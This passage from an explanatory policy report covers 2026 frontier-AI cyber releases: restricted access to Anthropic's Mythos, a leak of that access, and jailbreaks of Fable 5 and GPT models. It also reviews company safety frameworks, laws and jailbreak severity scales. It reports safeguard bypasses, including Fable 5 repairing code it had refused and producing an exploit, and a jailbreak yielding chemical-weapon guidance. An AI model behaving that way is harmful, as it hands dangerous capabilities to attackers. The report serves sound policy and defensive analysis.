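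The true backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic may have missed some repairs, and it sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. The counts also include flaws found by Claude models other than Mythos Preview, which makes it harder to credit the restricted model with the repairs. Still, by May some of the volunteers who maintain these projects had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

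Customers using a model on general sale repaired more flaws. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, which then ran on Opus 4.7, Anthropic's business customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times the number of open-source repairs Anthropic had counted by November. The comparison is rough because the customers' flaws may have been less serious, and companies can repair their own code without waiting for volunteers. But it suggests that the people available to do repairs matter more than having the best model, which favours giving many defenders a good model over giving a few the strongest one.

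Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, criticised Anthropic for withholding details and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The criticism is fair, but the denial is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's experience, or with the later test in which Mythos 5 crashed many more programs than Opus 4.8.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public records about five months into the project. Anthropic's summary page counted 421 repaired flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Claude had also overrated the severity of the flaws. Of those that both it and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. If the 10,000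 serious flaws were overrated to the same degree, about 5,600 of them would still be serious.

It's unclear whether the head start prevented any attacks. The Next Web reports that attackers had exploited 1.3% of the flaws that AI discovered, the same rate as for other flaws. If that rate holds while the number of known flaws doubles, as it is on course to do in 2026, attackers will exploit about twice as many. CyberScoop reports that AI played a limited part in the flaws exploited in the first half of the year, but Glasswing began only in April, so any effect had little time to appear.

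The head start was also shorter than Anthropic seems to have expected. On June 2, the company predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol 24 days later and reported that it was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test of exploit building. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, with safeguards, 93 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Researchers conventionally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, so defenders had about one normal repair period. They may have longer before a similarly capable model without safeguards appears.

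### A leak on the first day

Restricted access failed almost immediately in at least one case. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that several people in a private online chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was hosted. They had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks, but they still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the intrusion had affected its own systems.

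David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If 3,000 people have access and each has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is 95%, and giving more defenders access raises it.

A leak of this kind does less damage than a published jailbreak. This one let in a handful of people, and Anthropic could shut them out because it still held the model's files. A jailbreak posted online could give the same abilities to thousands of users of a public version. But someone who gets into a restricted model has fewer safeguards left to defeat. This group showed its access to a reporter, which a skilled spy would be unlikely to do. In a later review of misuse, Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its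 Mythos models, but the review could cover only activity the company had noticed.

### Who was left out

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. By then, it had admitted about 50 organisations to Glasswing and was adding about 150. Even if only 200,000 needed access, those roughly 200 organisations would be one in a thousand.

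The 11 launch partners all had their headquarters in the United States. The group added in June came from more than 15 countries and included more providers of power, water and health care. But Anthropic chose organisations whose failure would do the most harm, and it estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. That is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but small companies and university researchers would not qualify. They benefit when a partner repairs software they also use, but they get no help with their own code.

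Some governments had to wait as well. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the people in the private chat had Mythos Preview before the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. Vetted users later lost access to Mythos 5, along with everyone else, under the June export order. The US government restored access for some American organisations on June 26, but partners abroad had to wait at least four more days. A hospital or power company that relies on such a model for its defences therefore needs a substitute ready.

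Vetting also gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that a security firm's success, which used to depend on its staff, data and equipment, now also depends on access to models. OpenAI says that checking identities lets it serve defenders without having "to centrally decide who is allowed to defend themselves". This claim is more convincing for a basic identity check than for the highest tier, where OpenAI still has to decide which applicants have a good enough reason for access.

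### Comparing the releases

The releases of 2026 provide only a weak comparison of general release with vetted access. The best comparison would be to release the same model both ways and count the attacks that followed. Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits, so Anthropic had more reason for caution. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 under pressure from a government that had just forced a rival's model offline, and OpenAI's stated preference for broad access suggests that it would otherwise have launched the model more widely. Each company's choice also affected the others. Once GPT-5.5 was on general sale, restricting Mythos Preview could protect people only from the abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked.

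No catastrophe is publicly known to have followed these releases, but a few months is too short a time to reveal a small risk of disaster.

AISI found broad jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before their general release, and the developers still released all three. They treated the jailbreaks as faults to repair and based access decisions mainly on what each model could do and whether they considered its safeguards good enough overall. Three releases by two companies are a small sample, but the models and political conditions differed, so no single model or political situation is likely to explain the pattern. Of the three, only Fable 5 lost public access because of a jailbreak, and the government made that decision.

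Developers could get much better evidence about the benefits of access by admitting applicants in random order. If Anthropic has more qualified applicants than it can admit at once, it could hold a lottery and compare how many serious flaws are repaired by those already admitted and those still waiting. The difference would show how much the model itself helps. The counts from Glasswing can't show this because they also reflect the skill and resources of the partners Anthropic chose.

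## How policies, laws and severity scales treat a jailbreak

When the US government demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, there was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before the public loses access to a model. Anthropic acknowledged afterwards that developers had no common way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. Company policies and laws mostly cover what a developer must do before a release and are much vaguer about safeguards that fail later.

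### Company frameworks

Most large developers publish a framework for managing severe risks, and these frameworks follow similar steps. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a company identifies the main risks, sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. Developers also commonly commit to stop deploying a model if dangerous abilities emerge before suitable safeguards are ready, according to METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

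A jailbreak after launch doesn't fit this sequence neatly, because the safeguards exist but somebody has got past them. A company could treat the safeguards as missing, which would mean stopping deployment, or treat the jailbreak as a fault to repair while the model stays on sale.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy used to be stricter about this. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the original 2023 version, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under the October 2024 version, a model had to pass intensive red-teaming before general access, while sufficiently trusted users could have one under access controls and monitoring.

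Even then, Anthropic planned to respond to new jailbreaks with repairs. The non-binding plans it published with the 2024 version included retraining its classifiers, adjusting the model's instructions if a patch wasn't ready, and passing difficult cases to human reviewers, but not narrowing access (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since July 8, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

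Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. At the lower one, which concerns known weapons, it plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first generation. It recommends a stricter standard to the industry, under which a developer should make a strong case that its safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but doesn't guarantee it. At the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, even well-resourced groups should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably.

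Because of the words "reliably" and "sustainably", a bypass that works once in 50 attempts, or that the developer patches within days, may not breach the standard. The strongest jailbreak that Zhu and colleagues tested was reliable by most definitions, so whether it breached the standard would depend on how long it kept working. A standard that allowed no jailbreaks at all would be impossible to meet. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

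The policy sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research, but not for cyberattacks. The bypass that took Fable 5 offline therefore did not relate to any of these thresholds.

If safeguards fail after launch, Anthropic's policy mainly requires the company to report the failure. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it assesses how well its safeguards work and notes important changes to them. It says it would "strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, but the policy doesn't require it to pause because of any jailbreak finding.

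### What happens when rivals release similar models

Anthropic can also justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models already pose the same risk. If it makes this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how much the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major part, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. These rules make the creeping baseline described earlier visible but don't prevent it.

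Other clauses can make Anthropic stricter. If the company has a clear lead with a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it will delay deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures. The company wrote in a securities filing on November 10, 2026 that it had met the AI research threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what current ones had done.

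At that threshold, Anthropic plans to make its own red-teamers better at finding jailbreaks than its bug bounty participants. This goal is modest because AISI made much more progress toward jailbreaking Fable 5 than most bounty participants did.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's review of company safety practices, describes thresholds at which extra safeguards apply or the company may not deploy the model. Under the framework's April 2025 version, a model that reaches High needs safeguards in place before release that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A universal jailbreak found in testing doesn't by itself block a release, as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 showed.

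That version also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce that it is making the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, though this may not help much if the rival has almost none.

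Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels". Once a model reaches one, the company requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and reviews it before deployment. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the company may update the case and the safeguards afterwards if monitoring shows a need. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below the critical level for cyber but reached an earlier alert threshold, so Google DeepMind tested more often and brought in safeguards sooner. A jailbreak could undermine a safety case just as a new capability can, but the company decides whether that has happened.

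### What is binding

Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and also uses for the European Union's rules. The framework sorts capabilities into tiers for cyber, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as for sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic says it also covers how the company responds to safety incidents. Serious cyber jailbreaks therefore fall under a legally required framework, while the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

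The main government rules differ in how directly they affect access:

| Rule | What it asks of developers | Could a jailbreak cost users access? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it | If the developer's own framework calls for it | Yes |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Keep severe risks at an acceptable level | Yes, if it makes the risk unacceptable | The Act is, but signing the Code is voluntary |
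| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Offer the government early access to models | Not directly | No |
| White House Accord of September 29, 2026 | Set up safety teams and hire outside auditors | Not directly | No |
| US export controls | Get a licence when the Commerce Department requires one | Yes, as with Fable 5 | Yes |

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic supported it partly because it stops companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices when competition gets tougher. But the law lets each company decide most of what its framework contains. The duty to report critical incidents also applies mainly after serious harm has occurred, so a researcher's demonstration of a jailbreak would not normally trigger it.

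The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a rule that failed safeguards should limit access. Its safety chapter, from July 2025, covers cyberattacks and calls for safeguards that are robust to attacks such as jailbreaking. A signatory that finds a risk is no longer acceptable must act before proceeding, and the possible measures include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Code's examples of safeguards include giving vetted users access first and widening it gradually.

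However, signatories write their own criteria for what is acceptable, so two companies could respond differently to the same jailbreak and both follow the Code. METR (2025) published an example framework, based mainly on the Code, in which a company identifies a risk, analyses it and decides whether to accept it. A separate clause in the Code lets a developer do less testing if a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full assessment, but it doesn't let the developer weaken its safeguards to match a rival's.

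The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Act behind the Code now lets the European Commission evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

American rules require less. CyberScoop reported that the June 2 order lets developers choose whether to give the government early access to a model. The order also created a clearinghouse where federal agencies can share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part in it. Early access gives officials time to find a jailbreak before the public has the model, but under a voluntary framework they can't make the developer delay the launch.

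The White House Accord is also voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could affect how companies handle jailbreaks if they include auditor checks on how jailbreaks are graded and fixed.

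Export control is the only legal power that has removed a leading model from public use after a jailbreak report. The government used it ten days after issuing the voluntary order. But export rules contain no test of how serious a jailbreak is, so officials had to improvise one.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 try to supply that test. Anthropic published its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July, after drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on four axes:

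- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Output that an expert has to sort through to find the useful parts scores lower.
- Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
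- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding points roughly amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, and the total behaves somewhat like the harm formula used earlier. If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops and assigns CJS-0, just as a zero for g makes the whole product zero.

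The total sets the minimum level, but graders may assign a higher one, for example if the model found a new, critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't fix the bypass soon, or if the bypass becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

Anthropic gives an example for each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). A textbook example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, rates CJS-0.

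The earlier Log4Shell example shows how the axes work together. Before the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbroken model that found it would have scored well above zero for capability gain, so the grader would have gone on to the other axes. If the jailbreak worked only on Log4Shell, its breadth would have been 0, but the grader could still have raised the level because so much software contained the flaw. Now that the flaw is known, the grader would stop at the first axis and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, even if the prompt is public and works on the first try.

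This answer correctly describes how dangerous that particular output is, but it may understate the danger of the technique. Careful researchers often test a jailbreak on known flaws to avoid creating new attacks, and a well-known flaw will tend to produce a gain of zero. The same prompt might also find a flaw that nobody knows about. To rate the technique fairly, the grader needs to try it on tasks that existing tools can't do.

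The baseline also changes when developers release new models. After Anthropic let ordinary users of Opus 5 search source code for flaws, a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to do similar work would have received a lower severity rating. That rating would be accurate, but a developer can lower its jailbreak ratings by releasing more capable models, so the scale can't be used to judge whether those releases were wise.

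### The CNAS proposal

The think tank CNAS published its proposal, which also has four axes, on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality is the range of requests a jailbreak works on, and depth is whether it works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, including whether attackers could already get it elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique, from a single expert team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

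CNAS doesn't turn these into a number. It wants officials to use them to choose a response, and it lists four that affect the model itself:

1. The developer patches the jailbreak.
2. The developer corrects a wider weakness in its safeguards.
3. The developer limits access to users with a verified identity.
4. The developer ends public access.

The government can also protect likely targets, for example by helping them secure their systems if a jailbreak has made cyberattacks easier.

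CNAS wants the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to run a standing process for reproducing each reported jailbreak and its variants, testing them on models from across the industry and judging their severity. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. If this process had existed in June, officials would have had a routine way to check whether Amazon's technique could do more than Amazon had shown.

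Anthropic's scale applies only to cybersecurity, while CNAS's applies to any dangerous subject. CNAS rates long tasks on a separate axis, which is useful because AISI could get single answers out of Fable 5 within hours but never a reliable complete attack. Anthropic pays more attention to the work an attacker must do after getting past the safeguards.

### Rating Amazon's finding

Neither Anthropic's draft nor CNAS's article rates Amazon's finding, in which Fable 5 repaired code it had refused to review and in one case produced an exploit. The ratings below are based on the public facts, and several depend on judgment.

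| Axis | Likely rating | Judgment needed |
|---|---|---|
| CJS: capability gain | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right | Whether to count only what Amazon obtained or also what the technique might obtain |
| CJS: breadth | Low | Whether repairing different kinds of flaws counts as one task or several |
| CJS: ease of weaponization | Low to medium | How to weigh simple requests against the manual steps that followed |
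| CJS: discoverability | Zero or the maximum | Whether confidentiality matters more than how obvious the request was |
| CNAS: universality | Several requests in one domain | Whether it would also unlock other kinds of cyber work |
| CNAS: depth | Probably a short exchange | Whether the model could have done the manual steps itself |
| CNAS: unlocks | Low, if other models do the same | Whether harder exploits were also within reach |
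| CNAS: diffusion | One expert team at first | Whether other companies had found the same technique |

If Anthropic's comparison is right and the grader counts only what Amazon obtained, the finding is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other three CJS axes. On the CNAS scale, the appropriate response would be a patch. Ending public access would be hard to justify on either scale.

An official who suspected that the same requests could produce harder exploits would give Amazon's finding a capability gain above zero, and the rest of the scale would then count. Discoverability would be especially hard to score. Anthropic gives 0 to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential and the maximum to one so easy to find that it is effectively public. Amazon's finding qualifies for both scores, because Amazon kept it out of public view but asking a model to fix some code is a very obvious request.

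The scales would therefore have narrowed the June dispute to whether the technique could get the model to do exploit work that other available models couldn't do, but they would not have settled it.

### Developers grading their own models

A developer that rates a jailbreak as minor can keep selling its model and advertising its safeguards. The rule that graders may only raise a CJS level protects against some of this bias toward low ratings, but not in the most important case, when a developer rates the capability gain as zero and so never calculates the total.

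In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report from experience that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe their findings are. They add that a finding in one company's top category might matter little to another. Both work in AI safety research, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers. They support the CJS scale but want each company to publish its criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. Under their proposal, a researcher who disagreed with a rating could appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign off, and the decision would appear in published statistics.

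In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreak reports, grade them and tell every affected developer. Software security has had something like this since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began passing reports of flaws to the companies that could fix them. A clearinghouse would help with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, since a researcher in one company's bounty program may not be allowed to warn the others.

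Outsiders can check some ratings more easily than others. Anthropic's reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to anyone, doesn't require a confidentiality agreement, and lets researchers publish after agreeing on the timing. In its programme for biological, chemical and nuclear jailbreaks, participants need Anthropic's consent to disclose even jailbreaks it has fixed. Some secrecy is sensible when a prompt could help someone make a weapon, but it makes the ratings of the most dangerous jailbreaks the hardest for the public to check. One solution would be for government testers to review them confidentially.

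Some companies may not rate a reported jailbreak. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper told SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says it does so because such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

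### From a score to a decision about access

Anthropic says it will use the CJS scale to calibrate its response to jailbreaks. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It doesn't say at what severity it would limit the model to vetted users or withdraw it. CNAS includes those steps but doesn't say which combination of ratings should lead to each.

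A score is also hard to use because it can change overnight. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, and a universal jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 4 for breadth, 3 for ease and 0 for discoverability, because only a trusted researcher knows about it. Its total is 11. If somebody posts it online, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 15. A developer that waits for the higher score before acting will be responding to a technique that attackers already have. It would do better to decide in advance what to do at 15, and to develop a fix while the technique is still secret.

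Experience in software security is a reason to be cautious about relying on severity scores. For years, the US government based its deadlines for fixing flaws on CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10 that Anthropic cites as a model. According to Resilient Cyber, CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether attackers are using it or whether the affected system is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a decision framework that accounts for more of this context.

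The same applies to jailbreaks. A given jailbreak is much less dangerous on a customer-service chatbot than on a model that can operate a company's servers. Anthropic's draft doesn't score what the model is connected to, whether attackers are using the technique, or how many of them the developer catches. The last two matter a great deal when deciding whether to leave a model on sale.

A grader can also judge severity only after someone has found a jailbreak. A developer deciding whether to launch a model has to consider the jailbreaks that testers missed, which have no score. The scale can still help before launch if the developer rates the jailbreaks its testers found. AISI's work on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 would have been a good place to start, because outsiders could then have seen how serious a jailbreak each company would tolerate.

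### The draft since July

Anthropic has begun to use the scale's terms. In the system card for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". That statement covers only the top level and would still be true if the company had found a jailbreak rated CJS-3, or high. Readers would learn more if Anthropic published how many jailbreaks it had found at each level.

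At the end of November, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft. Some critics doubt that AI companies should own it. Resilient Cyber's writer compares this to software makers controlling the scores for flaws in their own products, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that sets widely used guidelines for software security. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, which had reached version 0.8 by July. The writer is a founding member of the project and admits to being biased, but the project also includes people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the NSA, which could make it easier to agree on one scale.

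Without agreement on how to rate severity, the same jailbreak can get very different ratings. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 and gives 40% of the weight to how many companies and models a technique works on. A prompt that works on all of them gets 4 points regardless of what it produces. Anthropic's scale gives the same prompt a zero if it produces only what attackers can easily find elsewhere.
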